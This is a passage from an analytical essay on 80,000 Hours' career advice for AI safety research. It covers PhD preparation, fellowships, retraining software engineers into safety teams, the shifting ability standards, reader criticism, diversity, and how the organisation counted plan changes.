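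Grades mattered much less. An American student needed a grade-point average of about 3.6, and raising it further helped little compared with doing more research. Batty correctly expected the requirements to rise, because many departments were receiving record numbers of applications. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, which now covers this path, suggests that a top programme would probably want a first-author workshop paper and a contribution to a paper at a major conference.

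All this is a big investment for someone who might not enjoy research. Batty thought it was hard to know without trying, so he listed some tests in order of how long they took:

1. Talk to a few people who are doing the PhD.
2. Take an online course or a university class in machine learning.
3. Enter online competitions.
4. Work through more courses and textbooks.
5. Read research papers and try to reproduce their results.
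6. Spend a summer as a research intern.
7. Do a master's degree that includes research projects.

The order is sensible because someone can learn in an afternoon, by talking to a PhD student, that they don't want that life. But the quicker tests are better at ruling people out than at showing that they would be good researchers. Leike pointed out that researchers have to be comfortable with questions that nobody can answer yet. Courses don't test for this, because they teach material that other people already understand.

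Reproducing papers is a closer match, though researchers disagreed about how useful a test it was. Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI, had recommended it as the main test in an earlier podcast interview, suggesting that people see how quickly they could implement recent papers and whether they enjoyed it. Leike would have put more weight on whether people found themselves thinking about research questions in their free time and whether they could explain new ideas clearly. Scientists at DeepMind could rely on research engineers for much of the implementation, so Amodei's test may be better for future engineers and Leike's for future scientists.

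Batty also suggested that people who disliked programming, or who cared more about policy or global poverty, might be better off with a PhD in economics. A statistics PhD could work well in a department that did machine learning. He thought other areas of computer science would usually be worse, because they mattered less to the future of AI.

### Choosing a supervisor and a topic

For students with offers from several programmes, the most important factors were the research group's standing and the supervisor. A group should regularly publish at the top machine learning conferences, which Batty considered much more important than the university's prestige. He told students to ask a supervisor's current students whether they were happy, and to check that their own research interests matched the supervisor's.

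Famous supervisors often had more money and better contacts but were too busy to give much feedback. A less famous one, such as a rising junior professor, could be a better choice, and some universities let students have one of each. Leike gave the same advice in the syllabus and again in 2018. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Critch's post argued instead that finding a powerful mentor was the main point of graduate school and that a Nobel prizewinner would be a good choice.

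Batty warned that it could be "catastrophic" if a supervisor left partway through a PhD, because the student might not find anyone else with the right expertise. The risk was real at the time because technology companies were hiring many senior academics. He advised students to ask whether the supervisor planned to move and to look for a lab with funding for the whole degree. Being near other people working on AI safety also helped, as did being near possible employers, which meant the San Francisco Bay Area for start-ups and big technology companies, or Britain for DeepMind.

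He recommended deep learning and reinforcement learning as topics, and thought reinforcement learning programmes might be easier to get into because deep learning was attracting so much attention. Students could work on almost any application, such as vision or speech, as long as they learned the underlying methods.

Leike told undergraduates to choose a thesis by its supervisor and not necessarily by its topic, because they would get more feedback if they worked on what interested the supervisor. In the later *ML Safety Research Advice*, GabeM is stricter with PhD applicants, calling the 80,000 Hours review "outdated" and telling them to do a PhD only if it will clearly help their career, they get along well with their adviser and they already have a solid idea of what they will research.

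### Leike's advice in March 2018

On the podcast, Leike recommended the PhD mainly because his safety team at DeepMind wanted to hire more people with one, or with equivalent experience, and couldn't find enough who were also excited about safety. He cared less about the degree than about the skills that came with it. Students could now learn the technical material from free papers and online courses, but he didn't think these taught them how to do research.

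Much of his practical advice repeated the syllabus. He advised undergraduates to study computer science and mathematics, choose harder courses, and publish at least one paper before applying for a PhD. He also advised them to go to the main machine learning conferences and read the papers beforehand, so that they could ask the researchers better questions than everyone else. DeepMind usually quizzed job applicants on computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning, which was another reason to take harder courses.

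He was firmer about two common mistakes. The first was trying to become an independent safety researcher early on, which in his experience tended not to succeed. The second was rushing into safety before building up skills, sometimes to avoid capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. He thought people who did this worried too much about capabilities research and should concentrate on career capital, meaning the skills, credentials and contacts that would make them more useful later. He expected that anyone who then couldn't find a safety job or lost interest would have no trouble finding comfortable, well-paid work.

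Leike also knew of technical work that didn't involve machine learning, such as the older MIRI research programme, which needed people with something like a PhD in logic. But he thought the shortage of machine learning researchers was much more severe, and expected them to make up a large share of the field within a few years.

Leike's evidence about hiring was first-hand and is some of the best support for the advice. But he was also recruiting, and ended the interview by inviting listeners who were really good at machine learning to come and work with him. The agreement between the main documents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Leike both wrote the syllabus and gave the interview, and Batty's sources for the review included research scientists at DeepMind, where Leike worked. The 2015 review consulted a wider range of people and gave broader advice.

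### Fellowships for PhD students

Open Philanthropy also paid for some PhDs. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) announced about $1,245,000 over five years for seven students, chosen from more than 180 applicants. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) announced about $2,325,000 for a second class of eight, chosen from more than 175. Nearly all the fellows had already started their PhDs, at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Oxford.

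The foundation agreed with 80,000 Hours that it was worth having more people with machine learning PhDs who cared about the long-term effects of AI, and it selected only fellows who were interested in those effects. Fellows had "a broad mandate" to decide for themselves which research would be most valuable, rather than having to work on a list of safety problems. The foundation planned to bring them together once or twice a year to form a community.

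Their research varied accordingly. Smitha Milli studied how a system could learn what people want even when they behave irrationally, which is close to the problem Leike worked on. Ruth Fong worked on explaining what goes on inside neural networks. Noam Brown had built the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to make neural networks much larger. The last two projects would count as capabilities research by most definitions, so Open Philanthropy was betting partly on the people and what they would choose to do later.

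A fellowship also made low pay much less of a problem. By 2021 fellows received $40,000 a year on top of their tuition and fees (Bergal, 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). A commenter on Critch's post had said that good American programmes usually paid a stipend of around $25,000. But fewer than one in 20 applicants won a fellowship in the first two years, so most people who followed the advice had to live on what their university paid.

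## How could programmers join safety teams without a PhD?

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours told strong software engineers that they could apply to some safety teams immediately and might be ready for others after a few months of study, a much quicker route than a PhD. The advice came mainly from Daniel Ziegler, who had left a PhD at Stanford and joined OpenAI's safety team, and Catherine Olsson, who had left one at New York University for OpenAI and then moved to Google Brain.

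### Why safety teams needed engineers

Much of the work on a machine learning safety team was trying things out. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that perhaps 75% of a research scientist's work was the same as an engineer's. He joined in May 2018 as the safety team's first research engineer and took over some of the scientists' programming, which gave Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving more time to think about their methods.

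One of those methods was called amplification. Suppose an AI system recommends a design for a city's transport network. The person checking the design may not know enough to judge it. Amplification splits the question into smaller ones, such as what the network would cost and how much the economy would gain. Each goes to someone who thinks about it for ten minutes and can pass on smaller questions in turn. The plan was to train AI systems to imitate these people and to predict the answer the whole process would produce. Ziegler thought researchers had to build prototypes to find out which parts of such schemes mattered, and that took a lot of programming.

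Some of the programming didn't involve machine learning. For instance, the team needed a website for collecting people's judgements and software to manage and speed up its experiments.

Olsson pointed out that only some safety problems were ready for engineers. One she cited was adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a program mislabels them. Researchers already agreed on which questions to ask and which tools to use, so a competent engineer could start contributing. Other problems needed experienced researchers because nobody knew how to begin.

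Ziegler believed that if OpenAI hadn't hired him, the team would have had one fewer engineer for at least the next six months. There were very few engineers, though. By the time of the interview, a second had just started and a third was due the following week.

### What the guide told programmers to do

Every job in 80,000 Hours' written guide, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), required a degree in computer science or another technical subject (or comparable experience), strong programming skills and an interest in AI safety. The benchmark for programming skill was the ability to pass Google's software engineering interview. Applicants usually also had to be willing to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

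Someone who met that standard could apply for general software jobs without further preparation. Other jobs required experience of writing and debugging machine learning algorithms. The guide named these employers:

| Employer | Job | Machine learning experience expected? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety team | Software engineer | No |
| MIRI | Software engineer | No |
| Ought, a nonprofit running experiments related to amplification | Research engineer | No |
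| OpenAI safety team | Machine learning engineer | Yes |
| DeepMind's safety and robustness teams | Research engineer | Yes |
| Google AI, which had related research but no safety team | Research software engineer | Yes |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Visiting research engineer for one or two years | Yes |

At least one safety team, Ought, was struggling to hire. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a list of grants with the reasons for each, explains that the fund had kept an earlier grant to Ought small because Ought needed staff more than money.

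The advice for people who needed machine learning experience was to start with the basics, either in an online course for a few hours a week or through training at work. Olsson thought many managers would agree to the training because their companies wanted to use more machine learning anyway.

The next and main task was to spend at least 200 hours writing and debugging well-known algorithms. 80,000 Hours suggested choosing a branch of machine learning that a particular lab worked on, reading a few dozen of its key papers, and rebuilding a few of the algorithms those papers relied on most. Readers didn't have to invent anything, keep up with the latest papers, or work on safety yet, and established algorithms were probably better practice.

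80,000 Hours also urged readers at this stage to email the teams they hoped to join and describe what they planned to study. A manager might suggest something better or tell them what to leave out. Olsson often saw people take on enormous reading lists, and she thought an insider might cross out half or two-thirds of the items. She also recommended goals that people could check, such as writing a program that can play an Atari game, because it is hard to know when you have "learned reinforcement learning".

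This is good advice, and it took little effort to follow. An email could save someone weeks of unnecessary study and could also reveal that a team wasn't hiring.

Readers who couldn't get a safety job could look for related work and move later, or apply for a one-year residency at a company such as Google, Facebook or Microsoft. 80,000 Hours expected engineering jobs elsewhere in the big labs to be more competitive than those on safety teams. (It has since added a link warning that work at a leading lab might cause harm.)

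### Daniel Ziegler's six weeks

Ziegler had a computer science degree from MIT, where he had helped prove that a file system would never lose data. Stanford admitted him to a machine learning PhD even though he had hardly any experience in the subject. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no research idea of his own that he thought would make a big difference to safety. He was also dealing with a medical scare, which turned out to be a false alarm.

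He took a couple of months off and then, in January 2018, decided to try for an engineering job. He asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare. Amodei sent him a list, compiled by his colleague Josh Achiam, of about 50 key papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

Ziegler and a housemate worked through the list full time for about six weeks. They covered 20 to 30 papers, reading each one for about an hour and a half and discussing it for half an hour. They also programmed a handful of the main algorithms, which took 2 to 10 days each. Some of these estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring, while others directly adjust how likely the program is to choose each action.

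They tried each algorithm on an easy task first, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and then on Atari games such as Breakout. They spent much of their time debugging. They lost a week to one fault before finding that a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, wasn't passing the learning signal back to one of its inputs. Their version of another researcher's algorithm also scored far below OpenAI's published version. Most of the gap came from small differences in how the two programs prepared the game images, and less of it came from bugs.

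By the end, Ziegler could turn the mathematics in a paper into working code. He still had gaps in the basics, which he "sort of skated by on" in his interviews, and he later wished he had spent a little more time on theory. OpenAI and MIRI both offered him jobs.

### Six weeks against six years

At 40 hours a week, Ziegler's six weeks come to 240 hours. Reading and discussing the papers took 40 to 60 hours, leaving 180 to 200 for programming, about the same as the guide's minimum. The real total was probably higher, because he and his housemate worked 12 hours a day in some weeks. The table assumes a PhD student works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year.

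| Route | Duration | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| The guide's minimum for practising machine learning | Varies | 200 |
| Ziegler, at 40 hours a week | 6 weeks | 240 |
| Ziegler, if he had worked 12 hours every day | 6 weeks | 504 |
| American PhD | 5–6 years | 9,600–11,520 |

So the PhD takes roughly 20 to 50 times as long.

That makes the quick route look better than it was. Ziegler's six weeks came on top of a computer science degree, earlier research and years of programming. Counting his time off, the interviews and the wait to start, he probably needed at least half a year to get from Stanford to OpenAI. PhD students also do research while they train, and Ziegler had hoped to do useful safety research during his PhD. When they finish, they can apply to be research scientists, while he had qualified for an engineering job.

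Even so, five years is a long time to spend qualifying for a job that doesn't require the degree. Someone who wanted to be an engineer and could already program well had a strong case for trying this route first.

### When a PhD still made sense

Olsson had spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience. She found the work solitary and the feedback slow, and she had no question she badly wanted to answer. In her view, undergraduates get used to other people setting their tasks, and a PhD suddenly takes that structure away. She recommended doing something else first, such as a job with some unstructured time, to find out how you work when nobody tells you what to do.

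She and Ziegler both thought they were learning more in their jobs than they would have in a PhD. Ziegler also liked being able to rely on other people's research ideas. He had to decide which team's approach was most promising, but he didn't have to come up with one himself.

They still saw good reasons to do the degree. Olsson compared a university to a hackerspace, a shared workshop where people can make good use of the equipment if they bring a project but tend to produce nothing if they don't. A PhD suited someone who had a project or needed to work closely with an excellent researcher for several years. The project didn't have to be about safety. Christiano had done his PhD in theoretical computer science before moving into AI safety, and Ziegler thought it was hard to learn to do research and to work on AI safety at the same time.

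Engineers mainly lacked practice at choosing what to work on. Ziegler made many of the day-to-day decisions about experiments, but he wanted to develop research plans of his own. Olsson said she wasn't yet good at picking a research direction and leading the work alone. Ziegler thought people who could do that were probably even harder to replace than engineers.

Olsson and Ziegler both thought programmers could take an engineering job first and still do a PhD later. Olsson said a year or so of engineering could be a great start to a PhD, and Ziegler felt much better prepared for one than when he had arrived at Stanford.

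### Could other people copy him?

Ziegler was an unusually strong candidate even before he started reading the papers. He also had direct advice from the team's leader, a housemate to work with, and enough money to go several months without a salary.

Olsson attributed much of her success to luck. She knew Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, slightly from MIT, and wrote to him when the company was looking for software engineers. If she had left her PhD in a different year, she said, OpenAI would not have been hiring so rapidly.

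These cases are hard to generalise from because 80,000 Hours interviewed two people who had got the jobs, and podcasts don't usually feature people who studied just as hard but weren't hired. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, raised this problem and said they ought to look at everyone who had tried the same strategy. Ziegler didn't think many people had tried it, and he expected most of them to need more than six weeks.

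When Wiblin asked for examples of failure, Ziegler mentioned a couple of people who had done trials with OpenAI's safety team. They were clever and good at software engineering, but they found machine learning too much of a pain and stopped. One of them went to work for MIRI. Olsson said the people she most often saw fail were those who read a lot without a specific job in mind.

Still, when Wiblin asked what fraction of software developers could make a similar move, she went "out on a limb" and said most. She thought the main obstacle was finding time to retrain. She had no data for her estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with the guide's own benchmark of passing a Google interview, which many working programmers would fail.

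One podcast listener set out to copy Ziegler's studies in 2020 while working full time, and describes the results in *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up*. Spinning Up is a free course that Achiam developed. The listener studied for about 15 hours a week over six months, or 360 hours in total, and spent the first half of that time on prerequisites. The listener was very pleased with the progress but "still very much a beginner".

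The guide recommended the other account, *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) by Matthew Rahtz, to readers who wanted to know whether they would enjoy the work. Rahtz reproduced the research behind the backflipping robot as a side project. He expected it to take three months, but it took eight. Getting the program to work on even a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing it. He also spent about $850 on computing, partly because he had to repeat his experiments, since the same program could succeed on one run and fail on the next.

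Rahtz had wanted to become a much better researcher, but he felt that he had become a much better machine learning engineer instead. He thought reading influential papers and writing critical summaries of them might have improved his research skills more. His experience supports the guide's advice for engineers, but it suggests that rebuilding algorithms was a poor substitute for a PhD.

The method could teach people useful skills, though usually not in six weeks. It is much less clear whether it got them jobs. Ziegler's timetable was not typical, and the guide's figure of 200 hours was a minimum.

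### Who would pay for the study?

80,000 Hours suggested that people who had to leave their jobs to study, and couldn't afford to, should apply to EA Grants the next time it opened. The Centre for Effective Altruism had launched this programme in 2017. *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants* said that smaller grants, such as £10,000 for a three-month project, could go to people changing careers. A grant of that length would have covered about twice the six weeks Ziegler needed.

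The suggestion was of little practical use. The latest round of EA Grants had closed on 14 October 2018, 19 days before the podcast came out. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Grants applications are now open* (2018), staff would let only 100 applicants past the first stage, and the programme didn't pay tuition fees for graduate school. The centre expected to hold another round in early 2019, but it never did.

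Nicole Ross, who took over the programme in December 2018, published an account of its problems in November 2019. Staff had kept poor records and sometimes promised grants verbally. At least one person waited around a year for their money, and delays left some recipients in difficult financial or career situations. In 2020, Ross announced in *Nicole_Ross's Quick takes* that the programme had stopped considering new grants. Anyone who had resigned and then waited for the next round would have been in trouble, though 80,000 Hours couldn't have known all this in 2018.

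In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund announced a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis, who planned to write well-known reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch, work through textbooks and study AI alignment. This was much like Ziegler's preparation, except that Lummis intended to start a machine learning PhD afterwards. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, thought time for self-study could be extremely valuable to people entering the field, but he was less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended in that round.

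Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, later looked up the results of 23 of the fund's grants from that round and the one before. Eleven had gone at least as well as expected, six had gone worse, and six had too little public information to judge. These were grants of all kinds, so they don't show how often retraining worked. But grantees who already had experience in the work they proposed seemed to do significantly better, which is a reason to be cautious about paying complete beginners to study.

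Funding for this kind of study has since become easier to find. *Career Development and Transition Funding*, for example, describes a programme that covers self-study and career changes as well as graduate school.

### The 2022 correction

In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to the guide saying that the need for software engineers in AI safety seemed even greater than in 2018, and that people didn't need to know as much about safety as the guide had implied. The guide had required only an "interest" in safety, so the note mostly reassured readers who thought they had to study the subject first.

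As evidence, the note cited *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (Jones, 2021). Andy Jones worked at Anthropic, an AI company focused on safety, and wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting its safety work. Several other safety organisations had told him they had the same problem. He traced the need for engineers to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers could now look for safety problems in a fairly capable system instead of only predicting them, but their experiments relied on custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code. Anthropic no longer made a firm distinction between researchers and engineers.

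Jones was recruiting, so he had an obvious reason to stress the shortage, but he also set a high standard. He wanted people who could already write a substantial improvement to a major machine learning library, or could do so after a month or two of effort. Every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before moving into AI safety. Jones thought that someone who knew the relevant mathematics could learn machine learning in a few months of full-time work, but the company was looking for "very, very good software engineers".

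A comment under Jones's post quotes a message in which Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said that about 500 people had applied to its machine learning bootcamp. Redwood had room for 30, even after expanding the course, and turned away many who seemed "very promising and competent". Employers could be short of engineers even while hundreds of people wanted to join the field, because few of those people could already do the job.

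The study plan has dated more than the general approach. Ziegler practised on Atari games with TensorFlow, but the more recent *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends learning its rival PyTorch and building a copy of GPT-2, the language model before GPT-3.

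## How able did readers have to be, and whom did the advice leave out?

80,000 Hours meant its advice on AI safety research for people with exceptional technical ability. It was never sure how much ability they needed, and in 2018 it began asking for more.

### How the bar moved

Under the 2015 advice, readers only needed to be able to do well in a highly ranked PhD or master's programme. In early 2018, staff spoke to some leading people in AI safety, who thought anyone entering the field should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so PhD programmes in machine learning.

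80,000 Hours didn't go that far, and settled on the top ten in its career review. 80,000 Hours (2019) described the change in a rough appendix to its annual review for 2018, under "Smaller mistakes and issues", and said it was "still unsure of the ideal recommendation".

If the programmes are about the same size, the top three have 30% of the places in the top ten, so the stricter standard would rule out most people who met the looser one.

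Both standards were tests of ability, and readers didn't have to take that particular degree. Zac Kenton, for example, was doing a PhD in theoretical physics at Queen Mary University of London when he came across the career guide and decided to move into AI safety. He then worked as a data scientist and had an advising session, in which staff put him in touch with safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. By the end of 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford. (He had also earned a distinction in mathematics at Cambridge, so he may well have passed the test anyway.)

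Admission to a PhD is an imperfect measure of ability. Departments care so much about research experience and recommendations that an able student at a university with little machine learning research can look like a weak applicant. The researchers who suggested the top three can't have had much data, since the field was so small and employers rarely find out how well the people they reject would have done.

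The wording changed again in Todd (2021), *AI Safety researcher career review*, which asked whether readers had a chance of getting into a top five graduate school in machine learning, and called this a good test but "not a requirement". None of the three people it gave as examples, Olsson, Ziegler and Chris Olah, had finished a PhD. Olah didn't have an undergraduate degree either. He had dropped out of university to help defend an acquaintance against criminal charges, started doing machine learning research independently, and eventually got an internship at Google Brain.

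| When | Standard for technical research |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Able to do well in a highly ranked PhD or master's programme in computer science or mathematics |
| 2018 | Able to get into a top ten machine learning PhD |
| 2021 | A chance of getting into a top five machine learning graduate school, as a test of fit |
| Now | Able to get into a top ten machine learning PhD, for future research leads only |

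The current review has separate tests for other jobs. 80,000 Hours quotes DeepMind's safety team, which said it would probably want to interview engineers who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. For theoretical work, the test is whether someone could have got into a top ten PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had spent their undergraduate years aiming for it.

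This is a clear improvement, because a single standard never suited jobs requiring such different skills. 80,000 Hours had already started to separate these jobs in its 2018 engineering guide. The current review still warns that the field can be very competitive and that a shortage of managers makes jobs hard to get.

### The people it had already advised

By the time the bar was raised, some people coached in 2017 were already following the old recommendations, mostly by doing graduate study in machine learning. Staff didn't suggest that these students switch, because they weren't confident enough in the new standard and thought the students had good fallback options in AI policy, machine learning engineering and earning to give. Staff admitted that they could have avoided the problem by finding out who was suited to the work before recommending it.

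Engineering was the most secure fallback, but neither it nor earning to give required a PhD, so a student who ended up doing either could probably have started years earlier.

AI policy was a less secure option. 80,000 Hours warned in December 2017 that its articles might draw unqualified people into policy, where it was easy to do harm. During 2018 staff learned that studying machine learning and working at an AI lab might be a good way into policy work, so the degree would have helped, though it wouldn't have taught anyone how governments work.

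The fallback argument is therefore a good reason not to worry much about students who had already started, but it doesn't show that they should have stayed for the whole PhD. American students could leave early with a master's, so someone who enrolled in 2017 could have left with little loss until around 2019. Advisers could have told these students what the researchers thought, and how uncertain those views were, without telling anyone to leave.

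Stating the top-three standard was also risky. It was the opinion of a few people, and it might have led someone to abandon a PhD they would have done well in. The problem probably affected only some of the group, since those 80,000 Hours had steered into graduate school were often in leading research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

### The 2017 risk analysis

In its December 2017 review, 80,000 Hours listed ways it might do harm, including encouraging people to pursue "overly competitive options (e.g. AI safety research)". People who tried and failed might burn out or become disillusioned, and so do less good in the long run.

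As precautions, staff tried to be clear about who was suited to each career, and encouraged people to test an option before committing to it and to gain some flexible career capital as a backup. Their example of this capital was a machine learning master's degree, which would leave someone in a good position even if AI safety research didn't work out.

The first precaution failed within months, when staff discovered that they didn't know who was suited to AI safety research. Advising readers to test their own suitability was better, and the PhD review had suggested many ways to do it. However, someone can enjoy an online course and reproduce a few papers without learning whether they would be among the handful of people a safety team hires.

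The third conflicted with another part of the same review, in which 80,000 Hours complained that readers were too keen on flexible career capital. Some were going into consulting or software engineering, when it thought most people should enter a priority path directly or perhaps go to graduate school. A machine learning degree avoids most of this conflict because it is valuable both for AI safety and elsewhere. Few of the other priority paths had a first step that was also valuable elsewhere.

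The list of risks also included readers' tendency to give too much weight to the specific careers on the website and too little to their own strengths or to options they might have thought of themselves. Staff found this hard to prevent, and the list of ten priority paths they published eight months later probably made it worse.

### "Demoralized, alienated, and hopeless"

The complaints became public in late 2018, when lexande wrote in the forum post *Towards Better EA Career Advice* that many friends usually felt "demoralized, alienated, and hopeless" after reading the 80,000 Hours website.

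The post also criticised the advice itself. The site scored careers from 1 to 5 for how easy it was to compete in them, but didn't explain what the scores meant, and it was vague about the standards people had to meet. Old pages contradicted newer ones. Whatever answers lexande gave, the career quiz recommended the British civil service, without asking whether the user was British.

The most serious criticism was about backup plans. The careers that effective altruists heard most about were so competitive that the vast majority of people who followed the advice would end up in a backup career, but lexande found almost no concrete advice about how to choose one.

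The complaint about vague standards was justified for AI safety, as the uncertainty over the top three and the top ten shows. The complaint about backups was less justified, because 80,000 Hours had named several jobs that a machine learning graduate could fall back on and published salary figures for one of them.

80,000 Hours wrote a long reply, apologising for the outdated material and saying it hated the idea that it had left people demotivated. It said it could either give careers advice to a large share of graduates who wanted to do good, or concentrate on the few skills that the most pressing problems lacked, which meant working with fewer people. It had chosen the second, partly because nobody else was doing it, and it didn't have enough staff to do both well. It also pointed out that some readers with a good chance of entering its priority paths had found the site too simplistic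 and stopped reading.

80,000 Hours referred readers to a planning tool that asked for a backup Plan B and a Plan Z in case a lot went wrong. Its suggestions for Plan Z included moving back in with parents and working at the deli from last summer. lexande replied that many people don't have those resources and that the deli might not hire them. 80,000 Hours doubted that advice on getting a deli job was what effective altruists most needed.

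lexande agreed that the narrower focus was entirely reasonable and mainly wanted people to think twice before recommending the site to every newcomer. One commenter explained that local groups, on official advice, were sending students to 80,000 Hours long before anything had filtered out the majority who weren't good candidates for its top careers. The same commenter accepted that this might still do the most good overall, but thought a community had some responsibility to look after its members. Another doubted that it did the most good, since talented people might also be put off by advice that seemed to take no account of what would happen to them if they failed.

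This affected many newcomers. 80,000 Hours reported that a quarter of the people who got involved in effective altruism in 2018 had first heard of it through the organization.

### Twenty applications and no offer

In February 2019 a medical graduate published *After one year of applying for EA jobs* under a pseudonym. The graduate had applied for 20 positions in the movement over 12 months and received no offers. They had ranked 16th out of around 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying.

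The 20 applications listed in the post took 298 hours in total, or about seven and a half weeks of full-time work. The longest, for a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours. Four involved some pay. The author sometimes felt that the movement's message was "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people", while knowing that nobody had literally said so.

None of these positions was at an AI lab or in technical research. The closest were management jobs, such as chief operating officer at Ought (which the author dropped because of visa problems) and project manager for an AI governance group at Oxford. The post is therefore very weak evidence of how hard it was for a machine learning graduate to join a safety team. It is better evidence of how talk of talent gaps sounded to an able person who believed it. The post circulated much more widely than its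 author had expected.

In the comments, another applicant described applying to OpenAI's fellows programme. They spent five hours on the application and 175 hours studying machine learning, including 46 on a project for the application. After more than six months, OpenAI rejected them but encouraged them to apply again. They did get a place on the Oxford programme that had rejected the post's author. This is only one case, but it suggests that rejection by one of these organisations was weak evidence that someone had no future in the field.

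*Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, an April 2019 response, encouraged job seekers to search more widely. It argued that 80,000 Hours sometimes left a career out only because nobody had investigated it thoroughly, and that its job board might be missing many promising roles. This advice is more useful to a doctor who is open to many kinds of work than to someone who has spent years preparing for AI safety research, which had few employers.

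### How many readers felt this way?

80,000 Hours told its critics that nobody had enough evidence to say "a huge fraction" of readers were demoralised. Plenty of people had also told 80,000 Hours that it had made them more motivated and ambitious. In its surveys, respondents "overwhelmingly" described its content as motivating, though it had also explicitly asked for negative feedback.

Those surveys can't settle the matter. In 2018, 3,909 people filled one in, or about one in every 400 visitors to the site. Readers who felt discouraged are less likely to have come back, and they had less reason to fill in a survey about how the site had affected their careers. If a fifth of all readers felt discouraged but were only a tenth as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up just over 2% of the responses, and the results would look overwhelmingly positive.

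80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was hard to find people who became less keen after reading its content. It expected there were some, but would have been surprised if they offset much of the good it did. In 2018 it added a section to the survey asking people how it had made their careers worse. This was sensible, but it still relied on unhappy readers responding. The critics' evidence was also selective, because it came from friends and from people who comment on forums. The proportion of readers who became less keen is therefore unknown.

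80,000 Hours kept its narrow focus but promised to make clear whom each piece of advice was for. It also said it would consider being more open about how competitive its top suggestions were and publishing more on easier options. It thought many people overestimated how hard some priority paths were to enter, such as government, where it believed a significant fraction of graduates could get valuable jobs. *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* had also covered broader categories of career, meant for almost any graduate. Government and these broader categories gave other options to readers who couldn't do AI safety research.

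### Top universities and one movement

Some critics also told 80,000 Hours that it focused on too few careers and causes, and that this put off people who might otherwise have become involved. The way it chose people to advise supports this criticism to some extent. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours described a typical top-tier applicant as someone who had studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, had read its material on AI safety and wanted help getting into a graduate programme. That year it also advised two tenured professors and a student who had come top of their Oxford class in mathematics and philosophy.

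An organisation with two or three advisers had to choose whom to advise, and strong computer scientists are easier to find at strong universities. But a degree from a famous university also reflects money, schooling and good advice at 17. Selecting people by university and then by admission to a top PhD programme counts some of the same advantages twice.

Money mattered after university too. The applicant who tried for OpenAI could afford the search because they had more than $10,000 in savings, parents they could move back in with, and other support. The applicant thought the movement was losing people in less comfortable positions. Another commenter agreed that the hiring process strongly favoured "elite (& highly privileged) applicants". Open Philanthropy paid people for its remote work tests partly for this reason, though smaller organisations found that harder to afford. The retraining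 route into engineering also favoured people with money.

Candidates also tended to come from within effective altruism. In 2018, 22 people who had made large changes to their careers told 80,000 Hours how they had first discovered the organisation. Eight said it was through effective altruism, and three said it was through a friend. Todd later listed being "convinced of the importance of long-term AI safety" among the signs that someone was suited to the research. He argued that even engineers should care about safety, because they would set better priorities and be more motivated.

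An employer can reasonably want that, but if a whole field recruits this way, it will probably end up with fewer people who question its assumptions, such as how likely a catastrophe is or which kinds of research would prevent one. 80,000 Hours wasn't the only way into the field, and labs and universities chose people by their own standards. Its selection methods show that 80,000 Hours was drawing on a narrow group, but not how narrow the field became as a result.

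80,000 Hours acknowledged in December 2017 that its community had "a significant tilt towards white men" and that its own team was even more unbalanced. Its full-time core team had grown from three white men in 2014 to seven white men. It worried that the problem would reinforce itself and that the organisation would "miss lots of great people".

It had tried several remedies, including looking harder for candidates from underrepresented groups and judging them by trial work, which it considered less biased than interviews. It also gave extra priority to writing about careers in which more than 45% of young workers were women, such as nursing, psychology research and marketing. This may have broadened the site's readership, but because AI safety research wasn't one of those careers, it did little for that field.

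A year later the full-time staff were eight white men and one white woman, although half of the 12 freelancers were women. By April 2019 three candidates from underrepresented backgrounds had accepted offers.

80,000 Hours also found older people harder to reach, and appealed most to people under 30. Many people told it that the fields it cared about lacked senior staff more than junior staff. It agreed that senior people were often the bigger bottleneck, but doubted it could switch its focus to them, because advice about choosing a career appeals mainly to people near the start of one.

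## How many people did 80,000 Hours count as following the advice?

In December 2017, 80,000 Hours reported that, because of its advice, over 15 people were in graduate school and aiming to do technical AI safety research. This is its most direct count of people who followed its advice. Most of its other figures cover every field it advised on, and count changes of plan weighted by how much good the staff expected each change to do.

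### What counted as a plan change

80,000 Hours collected reports of plan changes through surveys on its website and by asking the people it had advised. At first, it counted someone if their confidence in a career path, cause or next step had shifted by at least 20%, they credited 80,000 Hours with the shift, and there was a plausible story about how this had happened. Staff dropped that definition in 2015 because a 20% shift was hard to measure and didn't match what people normally mean by a change of plan.

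80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* set a simpler test. The person had to say that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. They also named their old and new paths and explained what had prompted the change, such as an article or a coaching session.

80,000 Hours counted moving from mathematics to economics within academia as following the advice. It also counted choosing a different degree course, which staff first excluded and then reinstated a few months later. It didn't count feeling more confident about an existing plan, or doing an internship in a new area if the person then went into the field they had always intended to enter.

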